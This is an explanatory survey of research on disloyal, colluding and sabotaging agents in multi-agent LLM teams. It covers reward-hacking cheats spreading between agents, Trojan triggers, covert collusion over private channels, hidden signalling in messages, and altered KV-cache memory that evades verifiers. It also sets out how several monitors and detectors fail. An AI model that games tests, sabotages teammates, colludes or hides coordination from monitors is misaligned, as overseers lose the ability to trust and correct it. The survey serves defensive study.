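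In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues temporarily added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50 running Gemma 3 27B. On a question about gender classification, the group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, where the model's own leaning was much stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so the effect persisted only through the opinions that the remaining agents could see each other holding.

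De Marzo and colleagues call such an outcome misalignment, meaning only that the group settled on the side opposite the one it reaches after an even start. The agents had no information except each other's opinions. Unlike these agents, a reviewer who can run the code has a way to correct a wrong answer.

### What one bad member costs a working team

Experiments on names and opinions can show that a few agents influence a group, but measuring the damage they do requires tasks with right answers. In *Among Us: Measuring and Mitigating Malicious Contributions in Model Collaboration Systems*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used ten sets of test questions on safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and following instructions. They took five copies of a small Qwen model, each trained for a different specialty, and added a sixth that tended to give wrong or harmful answers. They produced this malicious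 model in four ways: instructing it to do harm, shifting its activations while it ran, training it on bad answers, and training it with the rewards reversed.

The models worked together in one of four ways. In *routing*, a program sends each question to one model. In *text exchange*, the models debate or comment on each other's answers. A third design combines the scores the models give each possible next word, and a fourth merges the models' weights into a single model.

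Malicious models did the most damage to teams that used routing. On grade-school math problems, one routed team's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 26.0% after it gained a malicious member with shifted activations. The same model made no real difference to a debating team, which scored 65.3% without it and 65.9% with it. Across all ten tests, Yang, Ding and colleagues found worst average losses of 22% and 35% for two routers, compared with 5% and 7% for two forms of text exchange. Averaging the models' next-word scores produced no overall loss.

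When a router picks the malicious model, that model writes the entire answer and nothing checks it. Averaging six models' scores gives each model only a small influence on every word. One way of merging weights was equally safe because it kept only the models that improved the result. The researchers' conclusion that "deeper" collaboration is more robust doesn't hold for every method. One design pushes the next-word scores towards those of the best model and away from those of the worst, and its accuracy on the math problems fell from 56.5% to 22.0% when the malicious model had been trained on reversed rewards.

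Individual results from this experiment need some caution. The experiment compared five models with six, so it doesn't show what adding a loyal sixth model would have changed. One router's score on a safety test even rose from 51.5% to 77.7% when the reversed-reward model joined.

Models that had only been told to be harmful caused average losses of 3–4% in routing and text exchange, while models trained with reversed rewards caused an average loss of 12.3% in routing. Experiments that rely on secret instructions may therefore underestimate the damage from a model whose disloyalty is in its weights. The harm also grows with the number of malicious models. With five in the pool, performance fell by 88% on one safety test and 59% on the math problems. Outside supervisors that switched off suspicious models could recover most of the loss caused by a single malicious model.

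In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared teams of agents that split a job into roles. They made one agent faulty in each of six teams running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, either by rewriting its role or by inserting mistakes into its messages. The other agents were not told about the fault.

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss |
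|---|---|---:|
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All agents talk to one another | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy | Agents discuss the task under a higher-level agent | 5.5% |

The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchy, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors, but the ranking was the same with both models and both methods. The largest loss was 22.6% in writing code, where one wrong line can break a program, and the smallest was 4.7% in translation, where a slightly odd result is still usable.

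In a chain, the next agent sees only the coder's version of the work, including any mistakes. In a hierarchy, the higher-level agent sees several attempts at the same subtask and can choose between them. As with routing, the loss is greatest where one member's output is passed on with nothing to compare it to. If the imaginary software company replaced its five-way vote with a program that sent each change to one random reviewer, a saboteur among the five would have sole control over about a fifth of the changes.

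The hierarchy's good result depends partly on where Huang and colleagues put the fault. They corrupted an agent that proposed answers, but not the one that judged them. When they varied the fault's position in two of the other teams, faulty agents that assigned work did more damage than those that carried it out. A chain team solved 26.8% of its programming problems with a faulty coder and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. If the judge were disloyal, the hierarchy might well go from the safest structure to one of the worst.

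More discussion did not reliably help. In a two-agent team, conversations that ended in failure grew from 9.8 to 11.6 rounds on average after the researchers inserted errors. Obvious errors, which a saboteur would presumably avoid, sometimes improved a team's work because they made the other agents ask for a correction that also fixed an older mistake.

### Loyal agents that copy a cheat

In these teams, the loyal agents at worst failed to correct the faulty one. Loyal agents can also start to behave like a faulty one, as Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School shows in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. *Reward hacking* means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. Vaid's programming problems contain a faulty test that no correct solution can pass, and agents working alone rarely cheated on it.

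Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submitted code. The system labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

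The cheats in those teams arose on their own, so the two groups of agents might have differed in other ways. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained. One accepted cheat in the record raised the share of cheaters from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1, from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra, and from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

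It is too early to conclude that one developer's models are immune. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found Claude Opus 4.7 copying such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Hu and colleagues also found that agents built on small open-weight models could pass the habit on to stronger closed models, and that programs that assign work could come to favour the agents that cheat. Nakamura and colleagues observed in *COLOSSEUM* that false claims also spread among agents.

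According to Vaid, agents copy a cheat that their own instructions forbid mainly because they treat the "accepted" label as permission. Agents often cited the label in their written reasoning, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But permission can't explain everything, since most agents still copied the cheat after reading that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The record also shows agents a method that works, on a problem where honest code always fails.

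Vaid then tested how far one cheater's influence reaches, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

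All of this spread happened on one programming problem. On the second problem Vaid tried, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The 44% is therefore not a general rate of infection, and cheating seems unable to spread on some tasks. Some agents also cheated without seeing another agent do it. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

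Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In an experiment by Google DeepMind, agents told their collective about a cheat but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading.

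### Why a search for fixed traitors misses them

Methods that find liars from agents' testimony about each other treat loyalty as fixed, but Vaid's agents changed their behaviour while their weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same. If an operator had tested each agent alone before deployment, nearly all would have passed, and those results would have been correct at the time.

Probing their activations for deception might not expose them either, because agents that believe the group allows a cheat have no reason to mislead anyone. Vaid trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect the idea that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, or 0.35 with the labels removed. This is one small model, but the result suggests that a probe for permission could detect something that a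 probe for deception would miss.

A long record of good behaviour can delay detection. The sequential method proposed by Rose and colleagues raises an alarm when a running product of evidence, which starts at 1, reaches 100. If every honest code review multiplies the product by 0.9, it falls to 0.12 after 20 reviews. If an agent then starts cheating, the product must grow more than 800-fold, rather than 100-fold, before the alarm sounds. Regularly resetting the product to 1 would shorten the delay, but the method would no longer guarantee at most a 1% chance of ever flagging an honest team.

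Copying can also destroy the honest majority that the other methods depend on. Suppose one of the five code reviewers is a saboteur, and each of the four loyal ones independently goes along with it 7% of the time, the rate at which Vaid's agents cheated alone. In about 3% of cases, at least two of them will go along, giving the saboteur the three votes it needs. At 34%, the rate after a reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, this would happen in 42% of cases. Code review is a different task and the real rates could be much lower, but an operator who had correctly counted one saboteur would still undercount the disloyal votes whenever a loyal reviewer went along.

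Removing that saboteur would leave its work in the shared record, where the other agents can still read it. The change in the loyal agents may be easier to reverse. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the effect therefore came from the conversation and not the model, so an operator who has judged an agent loyal or disloyal has to check again when the agent's history changes.

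## Questioning agents and reading their messages

A company that rents an agent can't inspect its weights or activations, but it can ask the agent questions and read its messages to other agents. Several detectors need only this black-box access. They try to identify individual disloyal agents, unlike detectors of joint behaviour, which look for coordination across a group. In experiments they catch many saboteurs, but most can also flag honest agents that disagree with the others or make mistakes.

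### Questions that provoke a hidden goal

A *Trojan* agent behaves normally until something in the conversation triggers its hidden goal. The trigger might be a word, a type of sentence or a topic, and it can extend over several messages. An operator who doesn't know the trigger could test the agent for a long time without seeing anything wrong.

Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adaptive Interrogator*, automate the search for questions that make a Trojan reveal itself while the honest agents carry on as usual. A judge agent tries out questions on the group, and an evolutionary algorithm improves them by repeatedly keeping the ones that work best, changing them slightly and testing them again.

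The agents in the tests ran Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. Some triggers relied on words, syntax or meaning, and some attacks used human-feedback training to plant the hidden behaviour. Detection rates reached 100% in some configurations but were typically lower, and false alarms in groups without a Trojan were negligible. Because the questions evolve, the method doesn't need a list of known triggers and might find new kinds. But if no question provokes a reaction, the operator can't tell whether the agent has no Trojan or has a trigger that the search never came close to.

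### Personality scales and interview technique

An agent may also be disloyal all the time, without any trigger. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentXposed, a detector for such agents. It uses HEXACO, a psychological model that describes people by six traits. One of these, honesty-humility, is linked to deceptive and exploitative behaviour in people.

A language model acting as judge reads an agent's role description and early messages, and scores the agent from 1 to 10 on each trait. It updates the scores as the work goes on. If $s_0^{(k)}$ is the agent's first score on trait $k$ and $s_t^{(k)}$ is its score after turn $t$, the agent's average change is

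$$\Delta_t=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left|s_t^{(k)}-s_0^{(k)}\right|.$$

Questioning begins when the average change in an agent's scores exceeds 1. For example, an agent whose honesty-humility drops from 8 to 4 and whose conscientiousness drops from 7 to 4 has an average change of 7/6, which is just enough. The judge writes questions for each agent based on what that agent has said. As in the Reid technique, a method of criminal interrogation, the questions are meant to put indirect pressure on the suspect and expose contradictions. The judge rescores the agents after they answer and accuses those whose scores have changed the most.

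Xie and colleagues tested AgentXposed on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents answering multiple-choice knowledge questions. Each team had one agent that sabotaged the work in one of four inconspicuous ways. The table gives recall and *precision*, the share of accusations that were right, for two ways of organising the team.

| What the saboteur did | Recall, layered team | Precision, layered team | Recall, team of equals | Precision, team of equals |
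|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Argued for a worse answer | 77.5% | 83.8% | 73.8% | 81.9% |
| Introduced false information | 67.5% | 79.4% | 67.5% | 78.3% |
| Shifted the question | 70.0% | 78.9% | 66.3% | 77.9% |
| Delayed the work | 63.8% | 78.5% | 56.3% | 76.3% |

Saboteurs that only wasted time were the hardest to find. They harmed the answers least but made the team use considerably more computation. Two cruder attacks, one using an openly manipulative personality, were much easier to detect, with recall as high as 95%. When Xie and colleagues replaced HEXACO with the Myers–Briggs types or the Big Five traits, the detector did worse against all four covert attacks in every kind of team.

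Precision looks fairly good here partly because every team had a saboteur. The percentages in the table are consistent with 80 saboteurs in each condition. If so, AgentXposed caught 45 of them in the hardest condition and wrongly accused 14 honest agents. If the teams had three members, as in one of the follow-up experiments, there were 160 honest agents, and the false-alarm rate was about 9%.

AgentXposed looks for change, so an honest agent that reconsiders its position after reading new evidence may seem inconsistent and be wrongly flagged. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed baseline is a poor fit for teams whose members change roles. They also suggest that the saboteurs arguing for worse answers were easy to catch because they were so persistent. An honest reviewer who keeps insisting on a cautious solution might look much the same.

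AgentXposed needs no labelled attacks for training, so in a sense all six attacks were new to it. However, the same researchers designed both the detector and the four covert attacks.

They also compared two responses to an accusation. Removing the accused agent improved accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings, but lowered it on programming problems in all three kinds of team. Reminding the agent of its role improved accuracy on the programming problems by 2 to 4 points. The researchers think removal did worse because the team lost a useful member, and that loss would presumably be greater if the accused agent were honest.

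### Who said what to whom

Other detectors read the agents' messages without questioning the agents. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a team as a graph, in which each agent is a point and the lines show who sends messages to whom. A program converts each agent's messages into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A *graph neural network* then combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents it communicates with. Researchers call this step *message passing*, although the agents send no messages during it.

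Suppose each of four code reviewers has a number between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly it objects to a change. Reviewers A, B and C all talk to one another, while D talks only to C. In one step of message passing, each reviewer receives the average of its neighbours' numbers.

| Reviewer | Neighbours | Own number | Neighbours' average | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | B, C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
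| B | A, C | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | A, B, D | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| D | C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

D stands out because it objects much more strongly than its only neighbour. C also looks slightly odd, even though it agrees with A and B, because D is one of its neighbours. In a second step, D's number would reach A and B through C. A real network handles hundreds of numbers per agent and learns how much weight to give to each agent's own messages and to its neighbours'.

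The table doesn't show whether D is a saboteur trying to block good code or the only reviewer who noticed a flaw. G-Safeguard is trained to distinguish the two using past conversations in which the attackers are labelled. After each round of discussion, it estimates the probability that each agent is under an attacker's control, and it cuts the outgoing connections of those it flags.

Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on teams running GPT-4o-mini and tested it on those and on teams running GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The attackers had hostile instructions, poisoned memories or tools that returned harmful content. In one set of DeepSeek-V3 teams, 24% of the agents gave wrong answers at the start. After three rounds of discussion, that share had risen to 76% without G-Safeguard but only 32% with it. The detector also worked in much larger groups than those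 it had trained on. With 65 agents, it reduced the share of misbehaving agents after three rounds from 51% to 12%.

G-Safeguard could also do harm. When agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, more of them misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes tested. In the star-shaped network, for example, the share that misbehaved rose from 17% to 25%.

Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard's accuracy in recognising attackers was mostly above 75% in one test and above 80% in another, but they don't give a false-alarm rate. Accuracy alone can be misleading because, in a team of five with one saboteur, a detector that labels every agent loyal is 80% accurate.

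G-Safeguard also aims to flag agents that have picked up false information from an attacker. That makes sense for stopping the spread, but such an agent may still be loyal, so an operator would have to work out which of the flagged agents introduced the false information.

### Attacks the detector has not seen

Labelled examples are hard to get, and real attackers may not resemble them. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained a detector on normal conversations only. To give it something to detect, they added random noise to the embeddings of some agents. The network learned to place normal agents close together and the altered ones far away. In use, it gives each agent a suspicion score,

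$$s_i=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $z_i$ is the network's description of agent $i$, and sim measures how similar two descriptions are. The less an agent resembles the rest of the team, the higher its score.

G-Safeguard did better than BlindGuard when it had been trained on the type of attack it faced. Across 24 combinations of attacks and networks with GPT-4o-mini agents, G-Safeguard's AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00, while BlindGuard's ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 and averaged 0.79. The result changed when Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on hostile instructions and tested it on poisoned memories.

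| Network | G-Safeguard, trained on this attack | G-Safeguard, trained on another attack | BlindGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Star | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

G-Safeguard was only somewhat better than guessing on an unfamiliar attack. BlindGuard did better, but would still make many mistakes. In most tests it also beat three general-purpose methods for finding anomalies in graphs, but on tool attacks at least one of them usually did as well or better.

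The false alarms in this experiment depend on an unrealistic rule. Every team had exactly three compromised agents, and BlindGuard always flagged the three most suspicious, so it flagged an honest agent for each compromised one it missed. In an honest team, the same rule would flag three innocent agents every time. An operator would need a threshold that allows for flagging no one, and choosing it requires knowing how much honest agents normally differ.

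Honest agents' messages may differ a lot. In the code-review product from the first section, each agent looks for a different kind of bug, so a security specialist will write different comments from the other agents. BlindGuard can learn what is normal for a particular team, but it still gives better scores to agents whose messages resemble the others'. If saboteurs outnumbered the honest agents and wrote messages like one another's, they would start to get the better scores.

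Changes to the graph are a further difficulty. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* that graph-based defences have mostly assumed a fixed graph. Yang and colleagues note that deployed systems may create new agents and redirect messages while they work. Researchers have also compared graph methods with AcMAS, a detector that uses activations but requires white-box access.

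### Scoring agents on their work

A detector can assess the quality of an agent's contributions rather than whether the agent sounds unusual. In *SentinelNet*, Feng and Pan (2025) trained a small Qwen model to do this in debates. The model reads the question, a summary of the debate so far and an agent's latest message, and gives the message a credit score. They trained it on more than 100,000 pairs to score a good response above a misleading or incorrect one.

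Agents run the detector themselves and keep their own blacklists, so the system has no central monitor that could fail. In each round, an agent blacklists the lowest-scoring members of the group and ignores them for the rest of the debate.

The tests used groups of eight agents, three of them adversaries, and six sets of questions.

| Detector | Agents classified correctly |
|---|---:|
| SentinelNet | 86–92% |
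| AgentSafe, which gives agents safety guidelines | 74–79% |
| G-Safeguard | 68–73% |

G-Safeguard's result is barely better than labeling all eight agents honest, which would be correct 62.5% of the time. SentinelNet missed 9–14% of the adversaries and wrongly flagged 8–13% of the honest agents. The paper's abstract reports close to 100% detection within two rounds, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

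If one agent in a hundred is a saboteur, only about one in ten of SentinelNet's accusations would be correct, even at its best error rates. AgentXposed, with an estimated false-alarm rate of 9%, would do no better.

Feng and Pan tested their method on attacks missing from the training data. By the third round, groups under three unfamiliar attacks answered 83–88% of questions correctly, compared with 90–94% under familiar attacks and 97–98% without any attack. This drop is smaller than G-Safeguard's in the BlindGuard experiment, but it measures the accuracy of the group's answers, not the detection of adversaries.

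SentinelNet probably copes better with new attacks because it learned to recognise poor answers in general. Its training labels recorded whether an answer was correct, not whether the agent was disloyal. An honest agent that makes a mistake can therefore look like a saboteur and be permanently blacklisted. As Feng and Pan describe the algorithm, it always blacklists the lowest-ranked agents, so it would exclude someone even from a group of honest experts. A saboteur that gives correct answers while leaking secrets or wasting time might score well.

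A gentler approach is to reduce an agent's influence gradually. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score between 0 and 1, typically starting at 0.5. After each task, they update the score with the formula

$$C_t=C_{t-1}(1+\eta\,c\,r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is a reward between $-1$ and 1 for the quality of the team's answer, $c$ is the agent's contribution to that answer, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls how quickly scores change. As an invented example, suppose $\eta$ is 0.2 and an agent with a score of 0.5 is responsible for half of a completely wrong answer. Its score falls to 0.45. After ten such tasks its score is 0.17, and the team gives correspondingly little weight to what it says.

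If the agents work separately, each one's contribution can be calculated as its *Shapley value*, the average difference its answer makes to the reward across all the teams it could join. Once agents talk to one another, calculating these values would require rerunning the conversation for every possible team, so Ebrahimi and colleagues have a language model read the discussion and estimate the contributions.

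This method treats an honest dissenter better than BlindGuard does. If the judge reads the discussion correctly, an agent that argued against a wrong answer should lose little credibility, because it contributed little to that answer. But the method penalises poor work whatever its cause, so weak agents lose credibility even when they are honest. A low score is therefore a reason to rely on an agent less, and is not evidence of a hidden goal.

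Most of the tests had three adversaries in a team of five, running small Llama, Mistral or Qwen models. Credibility scores raised a Qwen team's accuracy on school maths problems from 65% to 75.5%. They helped in nearly all reported combinations, though one Mistral team's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the accuracy of the team's answers, not how many adversaries a given threshold would catch or how many honest agents it would flag. They also didn't hold back any type of attack for a separate test.

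The theorems on mutual testimony, which require an honest majority, don't apply to this team, where liars outnumber loyal members. A trusted judge outside the team, GPT-4o mini, rated every answer, so the system didn't have to rely on what the agents said about one another.

The result depends on how good that judge is. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, the Qwen team's accuracy on the maths problems fell by 54%. GPT-4o mini also struggled to evaluate code. On 50 programming problems, a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion, while teams with credibility scores solved 12% or 16%. The researchers concede that it might be simpler to give the task directly to a judge that is good enough to evaluate the work.

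Even majority voting beat credibility scores on the school maths problems, although most of the voters were supposed to be adversaries. Some of the adversaries had switched to the correct answer during the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that they may have been hiding their role or that the honest agents may have persuaded them. If they were persuaded, they were less determined than a real saboteur would be, and the experiment is weaker evidence of how well the scores would work against one.

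### What a message reader cannot see

All of these methods depend on disloyalty leaving some trace in what an agent writes. Yang and colleagues point out that agents can, in principle, hide signals in messages that no reader could distinguish from ordinary text, so two compromised agents could coordinate unnoticed. A clean transcript therefore lowers suspicion only of misconduct that the monitor would have noticed.

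Some agents communicate through a channel other than written messages, so they don't need to hide anything in their messages. While a language model reads, it stores intermediate results in a working memory called the *key-value cache*, or KV cache. Agents that run on compatible models can pass this cache directly to one another. It holds far more information than a short written message, but a person can't read it.

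In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (June 2026) gave several specialist agents different pieces of the evidence needed to answer a question. Each specialist wrote a short statement and passed its KV cache to a coordinator, which produced the answer. With Qwen3-4B, the coordinator answered 22 of 65 questions correctly, compared with 15 when the specialists communicated in text. The KV caches took up about 279 megabytes per question.

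A verifier could read the specialists' written statements but not the memory that the coordinator actually used. A compromised specialist could therefore write something plausible while passing on altered memory. Crude changes, such as random or greatly enlarged values, left the coordinator with almost no correct answers, but a filter that rejected memory with values of an abnormal size could block them. The filter didn't detect a subtler attack, which assumed full access to the coordinator's model and reduced the number of correct answers from 21 to 5. On another set of 100 questions, the same kind of attack reduced correct answers from 47 to 16, and the filter rejected none of the altered memories.

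They also trained a filter to recognise harmful memory. It did worse than discarding the same amount of memory at random when attacks were designed with the filter in mind. Detection is hard partly because an honest specialist may look abnormal if it saw evidence that the others didn't. Detectors that compare agents' messages have the same problem, but with messages a human investigator can at least read what the unusual agent wrote and decide whether it makes sense.

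Cryptographic signatures solved the narrower problem of detecting memories altered in transit. Brito and Baquero attached a code to each memory that depended on its exact contents, its sender and the accompanying written statement. The coordinator then accepted all 774 unaltered memories and rejected all 295 altered ones. But a disloyal specialist can still sign a harmful memory, and the coordinator will accept it.

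## Measuring collusion from what a group does

A coalition that achieves anything changes what the group does or who benefits, even if its messages contain nothing suspicious. An operator can look for those changes, as economists do when they search bidding records for cartels. This requires an estimate of how honest agents would have behaved in the same situation, and a poor estimate leads to both missed coalitions and false alarms.

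### Regret and coalition advantage

COLOSSEUM, Nakamura and colleagues' auditing framework, uses tasks whose benchmark is easy to calculate. Each task is a *distributed constraint optimisation problem*, in which each agent sets one or more variables and the group earns a shared reward that depends on everyone's choices. In one version, agents discuss their skills and working hours, and then each claims one software ticket or none. The group gains points for completed tickets, especially urgent ones, and loses points for the effort involved and for tickets that two agents claim. In the other versions, hospital departments share supplies and colleagues schedule meetings.

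The audit treats the agents' choices as a single step, so an auditor doesn't have to work out which of many earlier decisions caused a bad result. The auditor can also recalculate the reward with one agent's choice changed, without rerunning the conversation.

Let $F_n(x)$ be the shared reward for a joint choice $x$, and let $x^\star$ be the best joint choice. A coalition $S$ of two or more agents is *Δ-collusive* if

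$$F_n(x^\star)-F_n(\tilde x_S,\bar x_{-S})\ge\Delta,$$

where $\tilde x_S$ is what the coalition chose and $\bar x_{-S}$ is a baseline choice for everyone else. Groups of language models rarely find the best joint choice, so in practice $x^\star$ is what the same group achieves without collusion. If a loyal team earns 100 points and a coalition's choices bring this down to 85, the coalition is Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 15.

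Two confused but loyal agents could meet this definition as well. It also misses a coalition that takes a larger share of the reward without reducing the total. To see who benefits, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's *regret*, which is the reward it lost by not making its best available choice:

$$\delta_i=\max_{x_i} r_i(x_i,\tilde x_{-i})-r_i(\tilde x).$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the reward, and the other agents' choices $\tilde x_{-i}$ stay fixed. If an agent took a ticket worth 3 points to it when it could have taken one worth 5, its regret is 2.

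The *coalition advantage* is the average regret outside the coalition minus the average regret inside it. If the two members of a coalition each have a regret of 0.1 and the two other agents have regrets of 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.5 outside and 0.1 inside, so the coalition advantage is 0.4.

This measure works best when colluders persuade others to make poor choices. It may understate the harm when colluders take the best tickets first. The formula holds everyone else's choice fixed, so an outsider can switch to a taken ticket only by causing a clash. The outsider's regret may therefore be low even though it got a worse ticket.

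### A private channel for two agents

Nakamura and colleagues used these measures to test whether ordinary agents collude when they get the chance. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and compared these runs with ones in which all agents shared one public channel. They didn't mention collusion in the instructions or present the private channel as special. In a second condition, they instructed the two agents to maximise their combined reward.

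The researchers measured coalition advantage and also had GPT-5.4 score the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows the number of models, out of 19, that gained any coalition advantage over the control runs, and the number whose collusion score rose by at least one point.

| Instructions | Gained coalition advantage | Clearly more collusive talk |
|---|---:|---:|
| No prompt to collude | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
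| Prompt to maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Collusion is *direct* when it appears in both talk and actions, *hidden* when it appears only in actions, and *attempted*, or "on paper", when it appears only in talk. The counts in the table suggest that the unprompted agents collude mostly in hidden ways, and the paper's main text describes them this way. But its appendix, which tests the averages for statistical significance, concludes the reverse. Adding the private channel raised the collusion score by an average of 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero.

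The counts are misleading because one includes any gain in advantage, while the other includes only rises of at least a full point in the collusion score. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of 19 models would still show a gain about 32% of the time. For the prompted condition, where 15 models showed a gain, the corresponding figure is about 1%.

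The increase in collusive talk is statistically significant but small, and some of the talk may be harmless. In one unprompted message, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking, recommends another that suits the partner and suggests avoiding duplicates, as a good colleague might. One of the three scoring guides gives 2 points for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. It also lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so the private channel itself may have raised the scores.

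The scores also depend on how well GPT-5.4 recognises collusion. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts to check this. The rank correlation between GPT-5.4's ratings and the median human rating was 0.67 for the simple question of whether collusion occurred, but only 0.37 and 0.42 for the two guides that ask about influencing or manipulating other agents. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the rankings agree perfectly.

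The best evidence of unprompted collusion in actions comes from GPT-4.1-mini. Nakamura and colleagues increased the number of random starting points in its test from 10 to 50, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. However, they picked this model because it had already shown a large effect, so the estimate is probably too high. They call the result exploratory.

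### Roles, persuasion and networks

A coalition's power depends on what its members control. In the hospital task, one agent distributes supplies among departments. Coalitions that included this agent could benefit themselves while the group's overall regret stayed at 0.04–0.09, about the same as without collusion, so an operator who monitored only the hospital's total performance would have noticed nothing. When the same kind of coalition tried to do damage, overall regret rose to 0.16–0.30. Coalitions of departments alone had fewer ways to influence the result and were less successful. When they tried to benefit without affecting overall performance, their members' regret was 0.20–0.32, compared with 0.02–0.08 for self-serving coalitions that included the supply agent.

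In the ticket task, Nakamura and colleagues told colluders to persuade others by presenting poor choices as helpful, claiming authority or offering favours. They describe the first tactic as the most consistently effective, but it lowered the coalition's regret in five of nine combinations of model and network, the same number as claiming authority. Its main advantage was that it never raised regret by more than about 40%, while the other two tactics sometimes made regret more than two and a half times as high because both colluders went for the same ticket. Each combination had only five random starting points, so the ranking is uncertain.

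A coalition can also fail because its members choose badly. Agents running Kimi K2 passed up better options and gained little even when they could choose before everyone else, so the order of play wasn't what had held them back. A simple instruction to maximise the pair's reward increased their advantage more than instructions that encouraged deception.

The researchers used the meeting task to study the effect of the network. Adversaries in this task spread false claims about when colleagues were available. When they all repeated the same claim about one colleague, belief in it grew roughly in line with the number of adversaries, but the group's reward changed less. Claims about several colleagues did more damage to the schedule even though fewer agents believed them, so the amount of false belief in a group is a poor guide to the harm done. In networks where every agent could reach every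 other in one or two steps, loyal agents often checked such claims with others and rejected them.

### When the auditor doesn't know whom to suspect

An operator needs to know who is in the coalition before calculating its advantage. In the experiments, Nakamura and colleagues chose the members themselves. An operator would have to search for them, and the search creates false alarms. A team of six contains 15 possible pairs. If the operator tested each pair with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the tests were independent, an entirely honest team would have a 54% chance of at least one alarm. Searching for larger coalitions adds more combinations to test. Statisticians developed *scan statistics* for this kind of search, originally to find unusual regions on a map. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) applies them to agents when the size of the coalition is unknown.

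The private-channel test also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. Two agents with a private channel may do better without any ill intent, because they can avoid claiming the same ticket. To isolate secrecy, the control group would need to send the same number of extra messages in public. The tasks are also much simpler than most work. They have explicit rewards that an auditor can divide among the agents, and they leave out the delayed effects of earlier choices.

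An operator without such rewards can still compare how agents treat one another. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) makes this comparison in Liar's Bar, a game in which players can challenge each other's suspected bluffs. After two players adopted a secret channel, the colluders' challenge rate fell from 0.976 to 0.307, while they bluffed only slightly more often. The drop is very large, though the significance tests may overstate its certainty because the comparison pools games from three runs, and games in the same run may influence each other. In code review, the equivalent would be two reviewers who often object to their colleagues' comments but hardly ever to each other's.

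### Two tests for rigged bids

Firms in a cartel also stop competing with one another. In public procurement, builders submit sealed bids and the lowest wins. A cartel can decide the winner in advance and have the other members submit high bids so that the auction looks competitive. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) derives two tests for such collusion from a model of competitive bidding.

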